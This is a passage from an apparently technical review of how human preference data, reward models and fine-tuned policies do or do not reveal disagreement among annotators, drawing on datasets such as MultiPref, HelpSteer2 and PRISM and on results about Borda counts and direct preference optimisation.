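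What the groups mean also depends on whether the algorithm sorts annotators or rankings. MoPLEx, the method of Li and colleagues, assigns a type to each ranking, so one person who judges some prompts for accuracy and others for style could supply rankings to two types. Finding several types therefore wouldn't show that the rankings came from several people.

### Why two types can fit one continuum

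Suppose a population of annotators has no groups, and their chances of saying yes to a question are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If each annotator answers three times, a quarter will say yes three times, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. A model with two equally common types, who say yes 79% and 21% of the time, predicts exactly the same results. The two-type model would score much better than a one-type model on training data, held-out answers and BIC, so a developer might well report two opposed groups.

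The difference starts to show when each annotator gives a fourth answer. The share of annotators who say yes to exactly two of the four questions is 20% in the evenly spread population, but 16.7% under the two-type model. With about 580 annotators, that gap would be two standard errors. Adding a third type could then account for the gap, so a developer will tend to find more types as each person gives more answers. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend types as an approximation that is standard in psychometrics and economics, and easier to interpret.

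This mistake matters less if the question is only whether a reward comes from several people. The evenly spread population does contain people with different preferences, so rejecting a single shared reward is correct. The two-type model misrepresents only how those preferences are distributed.

A wrong model of noise is a bigger problem, because the extra type may not differ in values. Suppose all annotators rank three outputs in the same order, but some are careful and others are hurried. The careful ones behave as if their rewards were 4, 2 and 0, and the hurried ones as if theirs were 1, 0.5 and 0. A model that assumes the same level of noise for everyone will fit better with two types. The second type's rewards are the first type's divided by four, so the two types have the same values.

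When each annotator gives few answers, noise within one person can look like differences between people. For instance, if everyone guesses half the time, the pooled comparisons look exactly like those from a population in which half the annotators are indifferent and always guess, while the rest never do. Several answers per person can distinguish the two populations, because one answer helps predict a person's next only in the second, where some annotators guess more often than others.

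A two-type model should therefore be compared with stronger baselines than a single reward with standard noise. One baseline gives everyone the same reward but a different noise level for each annotator. If the two-type model doesn't predict held-out answers better than this, there is no evidence of different values. Another baseline is a low-rank model in which annotators' weights vary continuously. If the two-type model doesn't predict better than that, annotators may well differ, but there is no evidence that they fall into two types.

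## What structure has been found in real preference data?

Saravanan and colleagues proved that persistent disagreement is twice the difference between the rate at which two annotators disagree on a question and the rate at which one annotator gives different answers when asked twice. Most preference datasets provide only the first rate. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output again. Preference studies that report both rates for the same questions are hard to find, so the evidence comes from different people doing different tasks.

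Datasets also differ in whether they record who gave each answer, as *MixDPO* (2026) describes. PRISM and Community Alignment (3,196 annotators) do. Anthropic's HH-RLHF doesn't, although only about 115 people supplied its comparisons.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had information about the participant for only one answer in each pair. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

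The researchers chose pairs with large differences between the answers, so these should have been fairly easy to judge consistently. But participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that on the repeat counted as a change, so not all of the other 32% were reversals. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and probably more because only ten people took part. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

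If these had been forced choices, self-agreement of 68% would be expected both in the 80/20 population described earlier, where two equal groups lean opposite ways, and in a population where everyone leans 80% towards the same answer. It would therefore be compatible with any persistent disagreement from 0 to 0.36. The study can't narrow this range because participants judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pair.

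Taking the missing rate from another dataset doesn't work. The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. Combining the two figures would give a persistent disagreement of about −0.09, but a variance can't be negative. The tasks and instructions were too different for the subtraction to be meaningful.

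*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed with themselves and with each other, but on judgments of similarity instead of preference. Annotators rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, and every repeat was within one point of the original. Different annotators agreed much less about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's α = 0.33) than about similarity of form (α = 0.61). An α of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. These results suggest that each annotator had a fairly steady idea of what counts as the same meaning, and that these ideas differed. The study doesn't give a value for persistent disagreement, because it measured the two kinds of agreement on different scales.

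People rate less consistently when the wording changes. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and found 281 cases where one annotator had rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. In PRISM, the same person scored two near-identical exchanges at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs. Some of these annotators may have been responding to a real difference in wording, so the rates probably overstate the noise.

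### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers treated the difference in scores as a preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers restored them.

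In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, meaning that annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In HelpSteer2, 24% were. Agreement was low in both datasets. Cohen's κ, weighted to count larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Annotators can disagree on many pairs without having lasting differences. If four like-minded annotators each chose the better response 88% of the time and there were no ties, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are more informative, since inattention seems less likely to produce them. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

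To find out what the disagreements were about, the researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted them into ten categories. The most common were:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
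| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several sources of disagreement. For example, two annotators might prefer different answers, one 356 words long and the other 53, to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Others might disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to describe acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet.

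Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their categories make this plausible but don't prove it. The annotators didn't explain their choices, so three researchers assigned the causes by reading the responses, with moderate agreement (κ of about 0.6). A large difference in length can also leave one person undecided if they value both detail and brevity. To show that a disagreement over length is persistent, researchers would need to give annotators the same comparisons again, or find that the same annotators choose the longer response across many prompts.

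Disagreement follows patterns in the text. The researchers trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores, to predict which pairs annotators would disagree about. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to identify which was contested. A learner can therefore predict where people will disagree without knowing anything about the annotators.

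Standard reward models register this disagreement weakly. For a model trained on the combined HelpSteer2 labels, the average gap between the scores of the two responses was:

| Pair | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Annotators disagreed | 1.22 |
| Annotators had strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap for contested pairs was about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and ties. It was wider where both sides felt strongly than across contested pairs overall, so a small gap isn't a reliable sign of a divided population.

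*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) examines the reasons behind choices in general, not only disputed ones. The researchers took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and had GPT-4o suggest why the user might have preferred one answer. After merging similar reasons, they kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). A comparison could fall into more than one category.

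Over 89% of the distinct reasons that GPT-4o suggested fall into one of the 21 categories. The paper claims that the categories therefore capture over 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals, but the analysis didn't compare one user's choices with another's. The 21 categories are not an estimate of how many dimensions people differ on. For example, if everyone wants accuracy, it explains many choices but no disagreement.

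The researchers also asked 50 people to explain other users' choices by picking from a list of possible reasons. More than 70% of the time, the participants picked the reason GPT-4o had suggested, so its suggestions at least seem plausible to people. But the users themselves may have had different reasons.

### Strict and lenient annotators

When people score outputs instead of comparing them, much of the disagreement comes from some people giving higher scores overall than others. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses the scores three annotators gave to the emoji output of eight systems on the same 290 items. The annotators' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and their Krippendorff's α was 0.014, barely above chance agreement.

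Because every annotator scored every output, the variation in scores can be divided by source. Differences in annotators' general strictness account for 29.1% of it, and differences in their generosity on particular items account for another 22.9%. Both would cancel out if an annotator chose between two systems' outputs for the same item, because they raise or lower the two scores equally. Over half of the variation would therefore have no effect on these pairwise comparisons.

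The rest includes a small but real difference in taste. Annotators consistently favoured different systems, which accounts for about 3% of the variation and is far too regular to be chance. Another three annotators might have favoured other systems, so the results don't support a general conclusion about which system was best. The largest remaining part, 32.6%, mixes passing noise with each annotator's reaction to a particular output. Separating the two would require annotators to score the same outputs more than once.

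PRISM shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one shared reward model and then adjusted its scores for each of 1,394 annotators. The adjustment has the form

predicted score = α_i × reward + β_i

where β_i is annotator i's general strictness or generosity, and α_i is how far their scores move when the reward changes. Few annotators gave enough ratings to estimate these numbers reliably, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average, and pulls harder when there are fewer ratings.

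The adjustment reduced the typical error in predicting a held-out score by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for strictness alone reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting only α_i reduced it by 0.7%. Adjusting for strictness reduced the error even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone usually gives high ratings helps to predict their next one whatever they are rating.

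These differences in strictness seem to last. When Raj fitted the adjustment to earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the reduction was still 7.6%. The differences are therefore evidence of several people, but only for a learner that receives scores. In a comparison, β_i is added to both outputs and cancels. The value of α_i affects how confident the prediction is, but changes the favoured output only if α_i is negative. The adjusted and unadjusted models therefore both predicted 68.3% of choices correctly.

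### What modelling each annotator adds

Predicting comparisons better requires a model of what each annotator likes, as well as how they use a scale. When Bose and colleagues repeated their experiment on summaries with 150 training comparisons per annotator instead of 100, the gains from such models shrank:

| Model | 100 comparisons per annotator | 150 comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 60.0% | 63.7% |
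| Variational preference learning | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| PAL | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 66.5% |

When the data increased from 100 to 150 comparisons, the shared reward improved by almost four points. PAL's advantage over it fell from 4.5 points to 0.4 and LoRe's from 5.6 to 2.8, while variational preference learning fell slightly behind the shared reward. Results varied by about one point between runs, so only LoRe's advantage at 150 comparisons is clearly more than chance. Much of the advantage these methods had at 100 comparisons may have come from using scarce data more efficiently, rather than from learning individuals' preferences.

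The shared baseline on PRISM could also be stronger. Bose and colleagues trained only the final layer of a fixed model, and their shared reward predicted 61.0% of choices by new annotators. Raj adapted a seven-billion-parameter language model on pooled PRISM comparisons and reached 64.0% for new annotators without personalisation. The two studies divided the data differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that better training of the shared reward could produce part of LoRe's ten-point gain for new annotators.

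Raj's adjustment also had almost no effect on MultiPref, where it reduced prediction error by 0.5%. The formula for forecasting the gain had been accurate to within 0.2 points on four other datasets, but it predicted an 18% reduction on MultiPref. Raj attributes the failure to MultiPref's labels, which are ordered categories of preference and don't suit a method built for continuous scores.

We can't tell from these gains how many kinds of annotator there are, because LoRe's weights can vary continuously. LoRe's clearest gain on the summary data is only a few percentage points, and about a third of choices remain unexplained. Some of those are probably unpredictable, judging by how often people in the repeat test changed their minds.

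### What the responses leave out

Annotators comparing two responses can't show that they want something neither response offers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by writing the missing options themselves. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four responses.

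The researchers had selected three of the four responses to represent the two ends and the middle of a known difference in values. Most prompts covered two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy. For each dimension, the researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each participant's scores.

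In every country, participants spread widely over both dimensions, with substantial numbers in each of the four combinations. But the distribution had only one peak, near the balanced position, and showed no sign of two separate groups. This pattern fits a continuous range of values better than it fits a few annotator types.

Both findings need some caution because each participant's average rests on few answers. If the prompts were evenly divided, each participant answered about seven on each dimension. If participants chose at random among the three responses, their averages would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so part of the spread would appear even if nobody had stable values. The same noise could also hide groups, since two equally large groups less than about 0.3 apart would merge into a single peak. Checking how well people's scores on half of the prompts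 predict their scores on the other half would show how much of the spread is persistent.

The survey also showed that the model responses in ordinary preference data cover too narrow a range of values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. These answers covered the positions of only 41% of the participants. When a model generated four responses to a prompt, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Asking a model for four responses representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

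PRISM has the same weakness, even though its annotators come from 75 countries. Four standard training methods struggled to steer a model towards any of the values using PRISM's responses, and all did much better with the more varied responses. A small gain from modelling PRISM annotators individually is therefore weak evidence that they agree, because they may have different values that never came up in their choices.

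The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons among responses generated to differ in values. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see how a population divides on a question. They can also use the annotator records to check whether the same people keep taking the same side.

### Demographic groups or individuals

The evidence mostly suggests that differences between annotators don't follow age, gender or politics. If they did, a developer could model a few demographic groups instead of thousands of people. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues took a model of toxicity judgments that had a separate layer for each annotator and added layers for the annotators' demographic groups. The added layers brought no significant improvement in a comparison that included randomly assigned groups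 as a control.

Demographic groups may still differ in their average opinions. The model could already learn about each person from their own answers, so the result shows only that group membership added little to what those answers provided. Group membership might help more for a new annotator who hasn't answered anything. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group's average explains each member's behaviour.

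Raj's results for PRISM are similar. Of six traits (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English), only gender had a detectable relationship with the fitted adjustments, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms. Traits could still matter more for preferences between responses, which are different from toxicity labels, strictness and inconsistency. But in the five-country survey, where participants did choose between responses, opinions varied widely within every country.

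The relevant groups may therefore have no familiar name, and a learner would have to find them in the pattern of answers. That pattern would remain even if a developer removed all demographic information from the data.

### Groups found from votes

A public consultation in 2023 shows that votes alone can reveal such groups. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Polis places people who vote alike close together and divides them into groups. It found two groups, although most statements had broad support in both.

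Polis clusters people by their votes using K-means, so it needs to know which votes came from the same person. It considers only two to five groups and therefore can't conclude that there is just one. This makes finding two groups weak evidence about how opinion was distributed.

These participants voted on explicit principles, so their disagreements had more to do with values than disagreements over which of two summaries is better. But people may endorse a principle and then choose responses that break it. Comparing participants' votes with their choices between responses would show how closely the two are related.

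### Values, taste and care

Some of the differences between annotators come from how they work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing one. Annotators who agreed with others re-read the responses more often. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two at least twice, which the paper takes as a sign of indecision. Annotators showed no bias towards the first or second response. They also gave a reason for each choice, such as helpfulness or accuracy, but giving the same reason was not clearly associated with agreement.

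Even when annotators judge serious harm, it can be hard to tell whether they differ in how careful they are or in what they value. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careful readers may notice more harm, or people who consider nearly everything harmful may appear consistent because their scores are all close to 100. If the second explanation is right, a developer who filtered out inconsistent annotators to reduce noise would also remove people with more permissive views.

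How much annotators' disagreement reflects values rather than taste depends heavily on what they are asked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with format close behind in HelpSteer2. Disputes over refusals were common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2. The differences Raj recovered from PRISM were mostly in annotators' strictness. The clearest differences in values come from the five-country survey, where researchers chose the responses to bring those differences out.

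A reward learned from ordinary comparisons is therefore more likely to contain evidence that some annotators like long answers than that some are religious. Consistent differences in taste for length are still evidence of several people, and they may be easier to detect than differences in values because almost every comparison provides some information about them. But tastes in length and values also overlap. Someone who prefers a brief refusal to a long lecture may care about brevity, being respected, or both.

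The Community Alignment dataset could help separate annotators' values from their taste in length and format. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words, and many of them judged several conversations. A researcher could test whether choosing a traditional response to one prompt predicts choosing traditional responses to others, after accounting for each annotator's taste in length and format. If it does, the explanations could show whether those annotators had traditional values in mind.

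## What remains of the disagreement once it becomes a single score?

A reward model gives each output one number, and we can always read a fixed set of numbers as one objective. Suppose three outputs have rewards of 1.03, 1.17 and 0. These could have come from a divided population or from a single annotator who followed the Bradley–Terry model with those rewards. The same holds for any reward function, so its values alone can't prove that it comes from several people.

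The trained policy offers no way round this. Direct preference optimisation relies on a fact that Shirali and colleagues set out: any policy that could produce every output is the best possible policy for some reward, namely

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the policy's probability of producing output y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. Whatever the policy does therefore fits a single objective too.

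The numbers can still make one explanation seem more likely than another. Suppose a reward is higher for curt answers about tax and for chatty answers about cooking. Someone who thinks that one person's taste rarely varies that much by topic might suspect two groups of annotators. But the suspicion depends on that assumption about taste, because a single person whose taste did vary that much could produce the same rewards.

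Scores also can't represent the majority cycles described earlier, so a reward model removes any that occur in the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. That result must depend on annotators having varied rankings, since people who share a ranking never produce a cycle.

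### Average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward-model training ranks outputs by Borda count, or average win rate. They assumed unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to each output.

The proof is short. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering the reward of an output a can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss is zero. This gives

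Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a over c)

where both sums run over the other outputs c, σ is the logistic function, and p is the actual share of annotators who choose a over c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. The fitted model therefore gets every output's average win rate right, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. If we also count half a win for an output against itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every output. An output with a higher average win rate must then have a higher reward, and the reverse.

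The rewards depend on the annotators only through each output's average win rate, so two populations with the same averages produce identical rewards, however differently they split on each pair. Ten outputs, for example, have 45 pairwise win rates but only nine independent differences in reward.

The rewards of 1.03, 1.17 and 0 come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to an example in the paper. Output a is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The 10% who value b least also give a nothing. Each annotator always chooses the output worth more to them:

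| Output | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.03 |
| b | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 1.17 |
| c | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 0 |

Output b gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers a to each of the others and a has by far the highest average value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest. We can tell from the table of win rates, but not from the three rewards alone, that no single Bradley–Terry annotator produced the table, because such an annotator would choose a over c 93% of the time.

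Opposed opinions can also look like indifference. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered a range of options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their number. Above 0.8, half of the annotators valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The learned rewards closely matched the Borda counts. Options 0.9 and 0.4 each win half of their comparisons, so an output that half of the annotators love and the other half reject gets about the same reward as one that everyone finds mediocre.

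A subgroup can strongly object to the Borda winner, although *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects. In Shirali and colleagues' earlier example, 10% of annotators found an output offensive, but it won because the other 90% slightly preferred it. There were only two outputs, so no compromise was available.

The strength of the minority's objection had little effect on the score. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features and the differences in features follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the annotators' own weights. Each annotator's influence on that average depends on the typical slope of the logistic curve at their reward differences. The slope is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent and 0.007 at a difference of 5, so training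 gives less influence to annotators with strong preferences.

These patterns come from the Bradley–Terry loss, and a developer could choose a different one. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs loss functions whose best fits correspond to other classical voting rules. To interpret a reward as the result of a vote, a learner would have to know which rule the developer had used.

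### Compromise outputs

Shirali and colleagues extended the Borda result to direct preference optimisation. With unlimited data, training raises the probabilities of outputs, relative to the starting model, in the order of their average win rates. They illustrate the consequences with summaries of three lengths and three equally common annotator types:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
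| Reward for the type that likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the type that likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the type that slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

A policy that maximised the average reward would favour short and long summaries equally. Direct preference optimisation favours medium ones, which no type strongly prefers.

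However, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 above the others, which is what a single annotator who hardly cared about length would produce. Two thirds of these annotators care a great deal about length, but their preferences nearly cancel out. If everyone always chose the summary they liked better, medium would beat each of the others two thirds of the time. Its lead would grow to 0.69, and the reward would look like that of one person who prefers medium summaries.

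Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues simulated a similar case in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023). Two annotators compare coffees of different temperatures; one likes iced coffee and the other likes hot. For each comparison, the simulation picks one of them at random and doesn't record which. A model trained on the pooled answers as if they came from one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. The two annotators disagree about whether lukewarm coffee is better than hot, so their pooled answers make the two look about equally good.

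The researchers repeated the experiment with sentence length. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text, often words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used the two models as simulated annotators, each of which preferred sentences like those it was trained on. The policy was a third model, trained on sentences of all lengths up to 50 tokens. After further training on about 33,000 pairs, each judged by one of the two annotators, it often wrote medium-length sentences. When the researchers replaced the two annotators with a single one that preferred both short and long sentences to medium ones, the policy learned to write short and long sentences instead.

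At least in this case, one person with two tastes therefore produces a different result from two people with one taste each, because someone who likes both extremes chooses either of them over the middle, while each of the two specialists prefers the middle to the other's favourite. But a single annotator who liked lukewarm coffee would also produce a policy that serves it, so an observer can recognise it as a compromise only by knowing from some other source that nobody wanted it. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave which answer, but they worked from the comparisons instead of the finished reward, and the same approach failed on the sentences.

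### Rankings that depend on the alternatives

An output's average win rate depends on its rivals. This leaves a more distinctive trace than compromise does, because it can reverse the order of two outputs without any annotator changing their mind. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
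| Second type's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, output 2 beats output 1 50.2% of the time. Against output 3, though, output 1 wins 57.5% of the time and output 2 only 52.0%. If outputs 1 and 2 appear equally often in the data and output 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, output 2 has the higher average win rate. If output 3's share rises to 4%, output 1 does. These are the results with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data wouldn't prevent the reversal.

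The reversal could not happen if all annotators shared one reward and the same noise formula. An output with a higher reward would then do better against every rival, so it would have the higher average whatever the mix of rivals. In the example, output 1 loses to output 2 but does better against output 3 than output 2 does. The three win rates therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that win rates must meet if they come from a single score with a common noise formula.

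To use this as a test, a developer could have the same annotators judge two sets of comparisons that differ in how often each response appears, fit a reward model to each set, and compare the rankings. A reversal too large to be due to chance would rule out one shared reward with a common noise formula, but not one annotator who switches between the two types' standards.

To find out how often opinions differ enough for this to happen, Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They treated respondents' political leanings as annotator types and estimated each group's rewards from how often its members chose each answer. For each of 1,519 questions, they then looked for the smallest change in the sampling of the options that would alter the Borda ranking. They found one for 306 questions, or 20%, and in 136 of these the top option could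 change. In half the cases, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from equal sampling was enough. (This presumably means half of the 306, since no change of sampling alters the order in the rest.)

The total variation distance is the share of the sampling that has to move from some options to others. With four options, a distance of 0.23 could mean that one option's share rises from 25% to 48%. The paper calls this modest, but it is a large change to make by accident in a carefully balanced dataset. An accidental change of that size is more plausible in ordinary preference data, where the responses come from whatever models the developer is using.

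One of the 306 questions, put to 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Changing the sampling by 0.2 was enough to displace the Borda winner.

The researchers chose this question as an illustration, and they report that the Borda count and the average reward agree on about 80% of questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers. On those questions, someone who compared only rankings would see no sign of the three groups. The gaps between the fitted rewards might still change, and a more careful comparison could detect that. The analysis also treats everyone with the same political leaning as sharing one reward, so it misses disagreement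 within each group. In addition, the people surveyed were not comparing pairs of responses.

A policy can't run this test on a single fixed reward model, but it might have evidence closer to what the test needs if training happened in rounds. Dumoulin and colleagues note that developers usually alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy. Each round changes what the policy writes, and so changes the alternatives that annotators see next. That alone could make two outputs swap places between rounds. They could also swap because the developer hired new annotators or revised the instructions, so a policy that noticed the swap would have several possible explanations.

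### How much of the split reaches the policy

The penalty for moving away from the starting model affects how much of the annotators' split shows in the policy's behaviour. Suppose annotators divide 60/40 between two outputs that the starting model produces equally often. The reward difference is 0.4, and if the penalty weight β is 1, the trained policy produces the two outputs 60% and 40% of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, it produces the more popular output 98% of the time, and with no penalty it would always produce that output. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a policy which always gives the same answer can't express a lack of consensus, and proposes making policies proportional to the population's preferences instead. But even a policy that copied the split would look like one trained on a single undecided annotator.

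Training scales the starting model's probability for each output up or down, so an unpopular output can remain common if it was common to begin with. Anyone inferring the annotators' preferences from the policy's outputs would therefore need the starting model for comparison.

If people rate the policy's outputs directly during training, the same output can receive 9 from one person and 2 from another, whereas a reward model would have merged their ratings beforehand. However, in the basic form of reinforcement learning that Dumoulin and colleagues describe, the size of each update is proportional to the score, so over many updates, scores of 9 and 2 push the policy in the same direction as two scores of 5.5. Varying scores make training noisier, but on average they teach the policy nothing about who gave them unless something in the prompt or conversation predicts the score.

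An ensemble of several reward models also gives the policy a single number if the developer averages their scores. If a different model scores each output, the same text may get a few distinct scores. These would reflect different people only if each reward model had learned from different annotators. Models that learned from the same pooled data would also disagree, because of random differences in training.

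A reward that depends on the user passes much more of the disagreement on to the policy. Suppose a developer fits a reward function for each annotator type and scores each answer with the function for the type of person who asked. If the prompt contains clues to that type, the policy can get a higher reward by learning that one group likes short answers and another likes long ones. The argument about single objectives still applies, since "give each user what that user likes" is one objective, but that objective refers to several people with different tastes, and the policy would have to distinguish them to do well. Fitting separate rewards does not have this effect if the developer then combines them. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging such rewards and using the result to relabel the comparisons, which returns the policy to a single standard. Distributional preference learning also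 ends in one number if the developer trains on the low end of each output's range of scores.

Training can even remove disagreement completely. Shirali and colleagues consider a developer who gets an answer to every comparison from each annotator type and trains only on the comparisons where all types agree. Suppose one type chooses A over B 90% of the time and another 25% of the time. Both choose A in 22.5% of cases and both choose B in 7.5%, so the odds of A among unanimous answers are 3 to 1, the product of the two types' odds (9 to 1 and 1 to 3). Under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying odds means adding reward differences, so the developer can recover the sum of the types' rewards, and therefore their average, from the unanimous answers.

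The answers that pass this filter follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with one reward function, so they contain no cycles or reversals that could indicate several people. The paper proves that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward must ignore the comparisons on which types disagree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, using the filtered data raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

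### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

All of this assumes that the reward comes from people's comparisons, but developers now have other sources. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, and a language model can grade answers that a program can't check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains policies with a reward that comes from an off-the-shelf language model judging each answer against a checklist of criteria. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than having the judge give an overall rating.

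People may be even further from the reward when a model also writes the checklist. *Rubricon* (2026) uses machine-written rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on 1,204 health questions, with another language model as the judge. Experts had also written rubrics for these questions, but the researchers used expert rubrics only to evaluate the policy, on 500 further questions. The policy scored higher than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method.

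Human comparisons can still enter earlier. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses them to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it, rewarding both models when the preferred response gets the higher score. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods that used leading language models to label the judge's training data. Disagreement between annotators can then affect the policy's reward only through its effect on how these two models behave.

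Filtering the preference data can remove more of the disagreement. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a policy on preferences from a model judge. The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers keep only the pairs for which it makes the same choice both times. This removes bias towards the first or second response, but it probably also removes many close calls, including some that are close because the annotators behind the judge were divided.

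These papers show that the methods exist and can work, but they don't show what share of the reward in commercial systems comes from rubrics, model judges or automatic checks. That share matters a lot here because a judge trained on human comparisons may reproduce the annotators' average preferences, if imprecisely, whereas a program that checks a sum reflects no annotator's preferences.

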